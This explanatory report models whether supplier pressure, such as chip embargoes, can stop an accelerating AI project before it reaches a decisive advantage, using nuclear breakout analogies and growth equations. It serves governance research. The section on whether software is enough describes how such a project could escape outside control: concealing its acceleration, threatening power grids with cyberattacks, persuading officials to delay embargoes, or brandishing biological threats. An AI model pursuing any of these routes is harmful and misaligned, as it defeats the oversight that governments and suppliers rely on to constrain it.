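# Response lag against accelerating AI growth: models of whether outside pressure arrives in time

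## What has to happen before outside pressure can stop an AI project?

Response lag is the time between the moment an AI project begins to accelerate and the moment an outside measure against it takes effect. It matters most when a company or state pulls away from everyone else by using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones, while other people still control the chips, electricity and spare parts the project runs on. Those suppliers can press the project to slow down or stop, but their pressure works only if it arrives before the project reaches a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the rest of the world can no longer stop or constrain it.

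Governments already use this kind of pressure, though not yet against a runaway project. In October 2022 and October 2023, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, the controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.

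### The project and its suppliers

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how a project could pull ahead. AI systems add to the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems, and the cycle repeats. They estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level research and cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer's hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people leading companies now employ. No company has reached that point, but according to figures they cite from the AI developer Anthropic, the share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

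This loop can run on software alone. Better algorithms, data and training methods let a project get more out of the hardware it already owns, so cutting off new chips does not by itself stop the research. The project still depends on suppliers, because every automated researcher and every experiment needs chips, and chips wear out. It also cannot quickly make its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of scientists, estimates that building a chip factory takes three to five years, and the factory would still need machines from abroad.

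Most writers define decisive advantage as more than a project needs to resist outside pressure. The EA Forum reference page *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and adds that what counts depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a lead that its holder can keep indefinitely or even widen. But it is too late for suppliers to stop a project once it no longer needs them or can deter them, whether or not it rules anybody.

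Some doubt that a project would get that far. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that current cybersecurity cannot stop well-resourced states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so rivals might catch up by theft. If so, that point is further away or doesn't exist, and suppliers that respond slowly have less to fear.

### Four delays before a cutoff bites

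The four stages of the lag are detection, decision, coordination and depletion. A chip cutoff illustrates each one. Suppose a project starts to accelerate in January and its supply chain is spread across several states, with the chip designers in one, the factories in another, the makers of lithography machines in a third, and the makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, in a fourth. The real chain is about this narrow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that a single company, NVIDIA, designs the vast majority of AI chips. The number of months given for each stage below is illustrative and has no source.

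**Detection takes three months.** Developers use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could substantially automate research without outsiders seeing it. In April somebody notices, perhaps through a leak or an unexpectedly strong product. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats detection as the weak point in plans to threaten a rival state's project with sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists as one assumption behind such plans that AI progress will accelerate slowly enough for China to notice an American project.

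**The decision takes two months.** At least one government has to conclude that the danger is real and justifies an embargo, and then find the authority to impose one. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) think that timely intervention might require new legal powers. Getting them could take far longer than two months, because major legislation typically takes years (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

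**Coordination takes four months.** One state's embargo achieves little if another state sells the missing chips. The suppliers have to agree on what to withhold, how to police it and who bears the lost sales. They also have to detect chips diverted through third countries and block equivalent access through cloud services. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls depend on both abilities but provide neither. The cutoff therefore begins when chips stop arriving, which may be some time after the suppliers sign the agreement.

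**Depletion takes three months.** The project still has full data centres on the day of the last delivery. Depletion is the time it takes for its chips, spares and supplies to run down until the research can't continue. Three months is a generous estimate of how quickly the suppliers' cutoff would work, since the draft treaty puts the useful life of AI chips at a few years. Cutting off electricity would presumably stop the research sooner, if the project has no power source of its own.

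The sum is twelve months, so the cutoff that began with an unseen change in one January takes effect in the next.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other machines, similarly divides delay into observational, institutional and distributive lags. The first two correspond roughly to detection and decision. The distributive lag is the time society takes to adjust to gains and losses, which has no counterpart in a chip cutoff. The paper's scheme also has no equivalent of depletion.

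The stages need not wait for one another. Diplomats can sound out allies while their own government is still making up its mind, and a supplier that stops deliveries on its own starts depletion before the others have agreed. If two of the four months of coordination coincide with the decision, the lag falls from twelve months to ten. So the plain sum is an upper bound:

L ≤ detection + decision + coordination + depletion,

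with equality when each stage begins only after the one before it has ended. The bound takes the length of each stage as given, and that is not quite safe. Open negotiations may warn the project, which then hoards chips, and the extra months of depletion could outweigh whatever the overlap saved.

Preparation shortens the lag more reliably, because work that governments finish before the acceleration begins does not add to it. Chan and colleagues urge policymakers to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. If supplier states had already drafted an embargo and agreed on its trigger, the remaining lag would mostly be the time needed for detection and for the project to use up its existing supplies.

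### Two clocks with one starting point

Write L for the response lag and T for the deadline, the time from the start of acceleration until the project reaches a decisive advantage if nobody interferes. The response arrives in time if

L < T,

and the difference T − L is the margin. This simple form assumes that the measure stops the project outright once it takes effect; a measure that only slows the project buys less.

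The response lag and the deadline have to be measured from the same moment, the onset of acceleration. Suppose the deadline is 45 months after onset, detection takes 38 months, and the other three stages together take nine. The full lag is 47 months, so the response comes two months late. An easy mistake is to count the response from the alarm and the deadline from onset, which compares nine months with 45 and makes the response look early. A government can count from the alarm if it does so for both, comparing the nine months the response still needs with the seven left before the deadline.

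*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a reason to expect a gap between onset and alarm. It derives a reproduction number for AI research, similar in spirit to the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares how much a small improvement raises the productivity of later research with how much harder the next improvement has become. When it is above 1, improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next. But the rate of amplification rises smoothly from zero as the number crosses 1, so a project that has just begun to self-amplify looks much like one that has not. More hardware or more researchers can also produce rapid progress without any self-amplification. Outsiders may therefore be able to date the onset only in retrospect, which makes L uncertain even when every later stage runs on schedule.

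### When every doubling takes the same time

The simplest way to put a number on T is to count doublings. The doubling time, D, is the time that some measure of AI capability or efficiency takes to double. If D stays constant and the decisive advantage lies n doublings away, then

T = n × D.

The running example takes D = 4.5 months from Chan and colleagues, who rely on estimates that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training about that often, so the same capability needs half the computation. The number of doublings, n = 10, is an assumption. Ten doublings multiply the starting level by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and nobody has measured whether a project at that level could defy its suppliers. With these inputs the deadline is 10 × 4.5 = 45 months (own calculation, as are the other results from the running example).

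A project that doubles in size every D months grows by a factor of 2 to the power L/D during a lag of L months. For the twelve-month cutoff and a doubling time of 4.5 months, that is 2 to the power 12/4.5, or about 6.3. Most of this growth happens after the alarm has been raised. The project grows only 1.6-fold in the three months before the alarm, then quadruples during the nine months of deciding, negotiating and waiting.

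| Response lag (months) | Growth of the project by then | Months left before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 times | 39 |
| 12 | 6.3 times | 33 |
| 24 | 40 times | 21 |
| 36 | 256 times | 9 |
| 45 | 1,024 times | 0 |

Most of the capability growth in this table comes near the end. After 36 months, the project has used four fifths of its time but reached only a quarter of the final level, and the last doubling adds about as much as the previous nine combined. An observer who tracks only the capability level will think the project is far from the line until shortly before it crosses.

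With constant doublings, the twelve-month response arrives with 33 months to spare. It would fail only if the doubling time were 1.2 months or less, or if the decisive advantage were fewer than about 2.7 doublings away. The example also shows that institutions can be slower than AI and still respond in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a "timing mismatch" in which the interval between consequential capability changes is shorter than the time needed to respond to them. If each doubling counts as one such change, the running example has this mismatch, 4.5 months against twelve, yet the cutoff still arrives in time. The paper cautions that a mismatch does not prove existing safeguards inadequate, since restrictions may already cover the new behaviour.

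This reassurance depends heavily on the 45 months, and some published forecasts are much shorter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports forecasts from the AI Futures Model of the time from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Surpassing scientists is a different milestone from becoming independent of suppliers, so these forecasts do not refute the 45 months. Still, outside pressure that takes 12 months to arrive would be too late for a 9-month deadline, though in time for an 18-month one. Constant doubling is also the mild case, because AI that speeds up its own development may make each doubling shorter than the last.

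### Where the pieces of the model come from

The deadline for outside pressure depends on how fast AI improves, which growth economics can model. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, in which A is the quality of AI software, E is research labour, λ measures the returns to adding labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation, labour grows in proportion to A. If λ and β are then equal, A grows at a constant percentage rate, which is the constant-doubling case.

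The idea of comparing delays with a deadline comes from arms control, where the deadline is usually breakout time, the time an actor needs to go from a permitted position to a dangerous capability. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, notes that a 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty separated collecting information, judging the significance of a violation, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan applies the idea to a case in which two countries agree to pause AI development and the one that is behind secretly resumes. The leader keeps its lead if detecting the breach and restarting its own programme together take less time than the cheater needs to catch up, or if the agreed pause ends soon enough anyway.

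In Gan's illustrative calibration, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause. It falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, because the stock of computing hardware keeps growing while research stands still. An inspectorate that needs ten months to detect a breach would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

Neither L nor T is known exactly, so the condition becomes a probability, P(L < T). In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) let improvements arrive at random times and calculate the distribution of dates at which growth in their model becomes infinite. In one illustration, where each improvement doubles capability and the starting pace matches a 4.5-month doubling, the mean time to that point is 19.0 months, and the 5th to 95th percentile range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. A twelve-month response would usually arrive before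 that point, but it would be too late in about one case in seven.

The AI governance literature describes the institutional delays mostly qualitatively. Clymer and colleagues use the term "adaptation lag" for the delay when safety and governance measures fall behind quickly changing capabilities. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

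No published model appears to combine all four. Gan's comes closest, with growth, detection and response in one inequality. But the response in his model is to restart one's own research, so his condition doesn't require suppliers to agree or stocks to run down. Li and colleagues treat the deadline as random and leave out the response of outside suppliers.

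## At what point does outside pressure stop working?

### How nuclear inspectors measure the time left

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, published a model safeguards agreement in 1972. The agreement's objective is "timely detection" if a state diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons. The agency later defined both phrases numerically.

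A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which somebody could make one nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

The time available to respond depends on how much work remains. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days. Spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve. The agency aims to detect missing unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, the same materials in spent fuel within three months, and low-enriched or natural uranium within one year. These goals don't always leave time to respond, because an inspector who meets the one-month goal may discover that metal is missing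 only after it has become part of a weapon.

Nuclear breakout time is the time a state needs to produce enough material for one weapon. It became a target in the negotiations with Iran. In an April 2015 fact sheet, the White House put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and promised to extend it to at least one year, for at least ten years. The agreement that followed in July limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of the oldest type and a stock of 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. These limits produce a breakout time of one year, though the agreement doesn't mention that figure.

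Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making one significant quantity at 90 per cent enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,360 units if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The permitted stock already accounts for about 940 units, which leaves 4,420. At roughly 0.9 units per centrifuge per year, 5,060 centrifuges deliver about 4,550 units a year, so the remaining work takes a little under twelve months (own calculation). This estimate leaves out the time needed to reconnect the machines, which would lengthen it, and the chance that Iran reinstalls centrifuges from storage, which would shorten it.

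The calculation is easy because enrichment is close to linear. Doubling the number of centrifuges halves the time, and a 10 per cent error in their output changes the estimated time by about 10 per cent. The endpoint is a mass of enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh.

Most importantly, having enriched uranium does not make centrifuges enrich more of it any faster. A stock does reduce the work left to do, and by more than the percentages suggest, since reaching 3.67 per cent takes almost two thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran enlarged its stock and installed better machines, and in February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that breakout would take about 12 days.

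Even this endpoint is partly a convention, since a state with 25 kilograms of uranium-235 still has to build a weapon and a way to deliver it. Negotiators chose the earlier point because it was the last one at which outsiders could still see what was happening and do something about it. Inspectors can watch enrichment plants, but a state can hide a few dozen kilograms of metal in any workshop.

### A breakout time for AI

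A proposal from September 2026 would define a pause in AI development in the same way. Governments would pick a permitted level of AI from which a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, rather than freeze AI at its present level or simply cap the size of training runs. The dangerous capabilities are fully autonomous self-improvement and the ability to help carry out a biological attack on people; either one would count.

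The proposal rests on a difference between AI and uranium: each more capable AI model helps to build its successor, so going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to danger takes less time than going from 60 to 80. A permitted level can therefore be harmless and still leave too little time to catch someone who exceeds it. Because this kind of progress is hard to predict, the proposal aims to leave two to three years, in the hope of getting at least one. Aiming for only one year could leave just four months.

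That is a safety factor of three. In the running example, with 4.5 months per doubling, three years is eight doublings, so the permitted level would have to be 1/256 of the dangerous one. One year needs only 2.7 doublings, a factor of 6.3. The larger margin would still leave a year if doublings took 1.5 months, or if the dangerous level were 40 times lower than estimated. If both were true, the breakout time would be four months, which is the outcome the proposal was meant to prevent.

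That much room probably no longer exists. The proposal estimates that, at the present pace, fully autonomous self-improvement is one to two years beyond the best current models, and that the best openly downloadable models are six to eight months behind them. It tentatively favours destroying the weights of the strongest closed models, including GPT-6. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so this would set AI back only to the level of the open models. By these figures, self-improvement would then be 18 to 32 months away. That meets the two-year target only if the longer estimates are right, and even the longest is under three years.

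The rest would have to come from slower progress. Under the proposal, governments could allow a stronger model with fewer chips or a weaker one with more, and get about the same breakout time. They could also lower the permitted level if somebody leaked a more efficient training method. Iran reduced its excess stock under the nuclear agreement by shipping about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, but a published algorithm can't be removed in the same way.

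The proposal sets the minimum at one year because institutions are slow and many hold their top-level meetings annually, but it acknowledges that the number is arbitrary. For a biological weapon, one year looks too short, because the chip cutoff in the running example takes twelve months, which leaves no margin. Self-improvement allows more time because it is where acceleration starts, so a response that begins with the breach has the breakout time plus the deadline T. With a one-year breakout and the 45 months of the running example, that is 57 months. The proposal applies one threshold to both dangers, although they leave very different amounts of time to respond.

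Breakout time may also start out adequate and then shrink until it no longer is. In Gan's calibration, where hardware keeps accumulating during the pause, a voluntary agreement becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months and the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs more than cooperation is worth. Pressure can therefore fail well before the time left reaches zero. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, a commentary on the AI Futures Project's scenario of an American-Chinese pause, calls the accumulated computing power "dry tinder" and warns that a badly run pause could lead to a faster takeoff afterwards.

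### From four months to a decade

How much time a pause leaves depends heavily on which hardware remains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for such a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that breakout time may be too short while AI chips exist, because a country that defied the treaty could move quickly. If governments decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI nevertheless keeps the chips in place, under inspection, so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on verification and the will to enforce the treaty to make up for the shorter time.

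Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives an idea of how short the window for outside pressure could be. Finke considers how much notice a state should give before it leaves such an agreement. In the scenario, a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and has started to build a data centre for them. Developers' fastest plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre allow twelve months, but the fastest frontier facility so far took about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, so that members can resume in time to stay ahead. A response that took twelve months from the start of construction would come eight months after such a facility opened. That wouldn't necessarily be too late, since the data centre would only put the newcomer roughly level with the leaders, but it would be too late to affect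 construction.

Better algorithms shorten the time further. The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². According to an estimate it cites, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would fall below the monitoring threshold in about 4.2 years (own calculation). A single invention can shorten that period considerably. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at that rate. For this reason, MIRI would restrict research as well as hardware.

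MIRI also wants governments to act before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough, because running the model produces more efficient algorithms, which make up for missing hardware. Inspectors would then have to control how people use finished models, which is far more intrusive than limiting training.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on a fast response instead of a long breakout time. States would deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres. A saboteur can act alone and doesn't have to wait for chips to wear out. In the illustrative cutoff, removing the time for coordination and depletion would shorten the response from twelve months to five. Speed matters because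 the same paper argues that even a tenfold acceleration would compress a decade of AI development into a year, which is as long as the original response would take. However, sabotage doesn't make detection any faster, and it brings a risk of war that an embargo mostly avoids.

### RAND's economic finish line

All these schemes need a point beyond which it is too late, and AI has no equivalent of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. One candidate is economic: the point at which rivals can no longer catch up because the leader's income grows faster than theirs whatever they do. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models this with two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gap between them in three dimensions:

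- technology quality (x), or how capable each bloc's AI is;
- deployment intensity (z), or how widely its economy uses AI;
- hardware capacity (h), or how much infrastructure it has to run AI on.

Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, the gaps change over time roughly as follows, where y is the gap in income:

change in x = λₓx + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z − a penalty if deployment outruns hardware

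change in h = λₕh + μy

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close, for instance because the follower imitates the leader. The other terms connect the gaps. Developers learn from wider use how to improve their systems (β), better systems are used more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

If λₓ is positive, a lead in technology widens on its own, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. But a lead can also widen when λₓ is negative. While hardware is plentiful, this happens if βρ > λₓλ_z, meaning the loop between use and improvement is stronger than the forces that close the two gaps. In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9. βρ is then 0.81 and λₓλ_z is 0.04, so the gaps between the blocs widen, although each would shrink on its own.

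Sytsma calls such a self-widening lead a decisive economic advantage if the follower's available policies can't restore the balance in time. The report's threshold for extreme cases is a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. To reach it from equality, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. At that gap, a leader spending a tenth of its annual income on hardware would be spending the equivalent of ten years of the follower's total output.

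About half of the 4,000 simulated runs reached the hundredfold gap, and about a fifth returned towards equality. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. With a three-month head start, 39 to 46 per cent of runs reached the threshold, depending on how quickly capital adjusts. With a 24-month head start, 58 to 62 per cent did. Technology leads reinforced themselves in 96 per cent of the extreme cases, which took about ten years on average to reach the threshold.

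These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made technology self-reinforcing from the start in five eighths of the runs. Nobody knows whether the real value is positive. The comparison of interventions is more useful here. In each run that went on to a hundredfold gap, the follower acted when the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts both the leader's technology and its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell and deploy its AI.

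| Measure taken at a fivefold income gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strong full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Medium full-stack denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When technology leads reinforced themselves and strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, but strong denial still succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Sytsma concludes that the timing of the follower's intervention may matter more than its force.

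That supports early pressure, but the model is weaker evidence about a supplier cutoff than the table suggests. Strong denial lowers λₓ by only 0.06, while the simulated values run up to 0.50, so in most of these runs the technology lead keeps reinforcing itself after the intervention. The weak result therefore comes largely from how the model was set up. The simulations do not test a measure that stops the leader's research altogether, and the figures for the other cases rest on only about 80 runs. The follower also doesn't control the leader's chip supply, and the pressure discussed here depends entirely on that control.

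Sytsma stresses that an economic advantage does not determine who can coerce whom. A project might deter its suppliers long before it is a hundred times richer than they are, or it might become enormously rich and still depend on a Dutch company for lithography machines.

### Is better software enough?

People who expect superior software to be enough for a project to resist outside pressure usually mean that the project could then deter its suppliers. Those who say it also needs factories and power stations are mostly describing when it could do without suppliers. Both can be right, because they are talking about different dates.

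Cyber operations need little beyond computers the project already has, so it could begin them while its chips are still running. The draft treaty argues that even if defenders can eventually secure all critical infrastructure, AI systems will probably be able to attack it before that work is finished. During that period, the project could threaten the electricity grid of a country that joined an embargo, and suppliers might back down. But a cyberattack can't make chips, and one that damaged a chip factory would hurt the attacker's own supply. The suppliers' governments could also respond by cutting the power to the project's data centres, if they could reach it.

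A system that could persuade officials or voters would lengthen the response lag by slowing the decision and coordination stages, rather than bring the deadline closer. In the running example, the cutoff has 33 months to spare, so persuasion would have to add that much delay to defeat it. That seems like a lot for one embargo, but persuasion could do it by keeping a single indispensable supplier from ever joining.

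The effect of outside pressure on weapons design depends largely on the weapon. New missiles or drones require factories, materials and testing, all of which outsiders can obstruct, while a pathogen requires a laboratory. The draft treaty names biological weapons as a possible case in which attack takes few resources and defence is too difficult. This is probably the strongest reason to think that software could be enough to overcome outside pressure. But a threat may not be believable if carrying it out would also endanger the people who made it.

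But construction takes time. Sytsma cites 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre, though Finke's four-month example shows that data centres can go up much faster. A project that waited until month 45 to start building a factory would finish it between month 75 and month 123. If it started on the first day, it could finish between month 30 and month 78. The lithography machines would still have to come from ASML, which makes only about 60 of the most advanced ones a year and itself depends on a single company, Carl Zeiss, for the optics. A project with its own factory would therefore still depend on companies further up the supply chain.

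Advanced AI might shorten these times by designing simpler equipment or directing construction robots. It is unclear by how much, because past building times reflect human engineers and ordinary permits. The physical argument is also weaker when the project belongs to a state that already has chip factories and power stations. The relevant outsiders are then the makers of tools and materials, whose refusal to sell would take longer to have an effect.

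In Gan's model, whether a secret project beats a pause depends on how winning is defined. If the leading country pauses for 36 months and its rival secretly continues from the beginning, the rival overtakes it. The rival then has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. If the leader restarts on schedule, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. The secret project has therefore won if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting harm, but not if winning means reaching that level of AI first.

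The earlier date is safer for suppliers to plan around. They can rely on a later finish line only if they are sure the project can't frighten them or talk them out of acting before then, which depends on their own defences as much as on the project. If those defences hold, the time needed to build a chip factory gives suppliers longer to act. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the 2.5 to 6.5 years needed for a factory correspond to about 7 to 17 further doublings. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, extra doublings extend the deadline by much less, and the exact finish line matters less.

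## What changes when each doubling is faster than the last?

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out what might happen if computers took over making computers faster. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells the idea in its simplest form. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Then AI systems running on those computers take over. Their first doubling also takes two years, but each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. However many doublings follow, they take less than four years in total, while human researchers would need the full four years for two doublings.

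Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and every two years once the artificial research community is as large as the human one. The time until growth becomes infinite then depends on the annual budget. If one year's budget, at starting prices, buys as much computing capacity as the whole human research community represents, it takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

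Once the machines far outnumber the people in Solomonoff's equations, each doubling of the research community takes half as long as the one before, as in Ord's version (own calculation). The community would then become infinitely large at a finite date. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations stop working somewhere before that point, though he thought the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold first. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) likewise called his own version of the argument an illustration and not a plausible scenario.

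### Adding up shrinking doublings

Let D be the length of the first doubling and q the shrink ratio, the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. The doublings then take D, Dq, Dq² and so on, and n of them take

T = D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q).

To see why, multiply the whole series by q and subtract the result from the original. Every term cancels except the first, D, and a final Dqⁿ, which leaves T(1 − q) = D(1 − qⁿ). If q is below 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total approaches

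D/(1 − q).

In Solomonoff's example, the limit on the total time is 2/(1 − ½), or four years. If q is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so n doublings take n × D. If q is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the total time has no limit.

Whether q is above or below 1 depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half, so q is 0.75. If the pattern continues, growth becomes infinite eight months after the start.

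Now suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second needs six, which takes two researchers three months. The third needs 18, which takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress slows. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time the workforce doubles.

### Where the shrink ratio comes from

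The growth equation used by Chan and colleagues, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, contains the same race. Under full automation, research labour E is proportional to software quality A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+s), with s = λ − β.

The constant c sets the starting pace. The return to extra labour, λ, is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage improvement a fixed workforce can make in a month. The difference, s = λ − β, is the return to extra labour minus this growing difficulty.

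Ord derives the same exponent by writing labour as computing hardware multiplied by software efficiency. In this model, suppliers can lower c by taking hardware away, which makes everything happen more slowly, but this does not change s.

Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^s. Each time A doubles, this rate rises by a factor of 2^s. On the way from 2 to 4, the project goes through the same percentage steps as on the way from 1 to 2, but takes each of them 2^s times as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(−s) times as long as the first, and the same holds for every later pair:

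q = 2^(−s).

When s = 0, q is 1 and the doubling time stays constant. When s = 1, q is one half, as in Solomonoff's example. When s is negative, q is greater than 1.

### A limit of 19 months

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Each value is an average of central estimates for three subfields of AI research from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). These values give s = 0.39, so the growth rate rises by about 31 per cent with each doubling, and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the running example.

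They then calculate when progress would be ten times as fast as today. If each doubling makes progress 31 per cent faster, that takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. They round up to nine, which would take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues stop there, but the same numbers also give an upper limit on how long a response can take. With q at 0.763 before rounding, D/(1 − q) is 19.0 months (own calculation, as are the other results for the running example in this section). Under this model, the project reaches a decisive advantage within 19 months of the onset of acceleration, whatever level of capability that requires, so any response with a longer lag arrives too late.

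No real project becomes infinitely capable. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. But the response can come too late long before these limits matter. As Ord notes, a formula like this one may fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities. In the running example, it has to hold for ten doublings.

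When each doubling is faster than the last, the ten doublings take 17.7 months, compared with 45 when each takes 4.5 months. The chip cutoff, which takes twelve months, still arrives in time, but with 5.7 months to spare instead of 33. A two-year response, which had 21 months to spare when the doubling time was constant, now arrives too late.

| Response lag (months) | Growth, constant doublings | Growth, shrinking doublings | Pace of progress compared with the start, shrinking doublings |
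|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 times | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 | 6.3 times | 13 times | 2.7 times |
| 15 | 10 times | 54 times | 4.8 times |
| 17 | 14 times | 320 times | 9.5 times |
| 18 | 16 times | 1,900 times | 19 times |
| 24 | 40 times | past the limit | past the limit |

For the first six months the two projects are almost the same size, so an outsider who measured only their size could hardly tell which one was accelerating. The later figures are extremely sensitive to the inputs. Rounding q from 0.763 to 0.76 barely changes the result at twelve months, but it raises the growth at 17 months from about 320-fold to about 400-fold. Nobody knows the inputs precisely enough to treat the last rows of the table as forecasts.

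### What a later finish line or a faster response would buy

Suppose a decisive advantage takes twenty doublings instead of ten, so the project must become a million times as capable instead of a thousand. This moves the deadline from 45 months to 90 if every doubling takes the same time, but only from 17.7 months to 18.9 if each doubling is faster than the last. In the 18.9-month case, if suppliers are right that the project needs far more capability than others think, they gain only about five weeks.

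Needing fewer doublings would still make a difference. If the project needed only five, the deadline would be 14 months, and with three it would be 10.5 months, too soon for the chip cutoff. This is because the early doublings are the slowest, with the first three taking more than half of the 19 months.

All of this assumes that the project finishes when it reaches a certain level of capability. If it needs a new chip factory instead, and AI can't speed up the years of construction, a project that starts building on the first day still has to wait until at least month 30. Suppliers whose defences held until then would have more time than the 19-month limit, but for the last eleven months they would face a project whose abilities the formula can no longer describe.

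Acceleration also changes how much a faster response is worth. With constant doublings, responding a month earlier always means facing a project about 14 per cent smaller. With shrinking doublings, the benefit depends on how long the lag already is:

- Cutting the lag from six months to five reduces the project's growth from 2.6-fold to 2.2-fold.
- Cutting it from twelve months to eleven reduces it from 13-fold to 9-fold.
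- Cutting it from 17 months to 16 reduces it from about 320-fold to about 114-fold.

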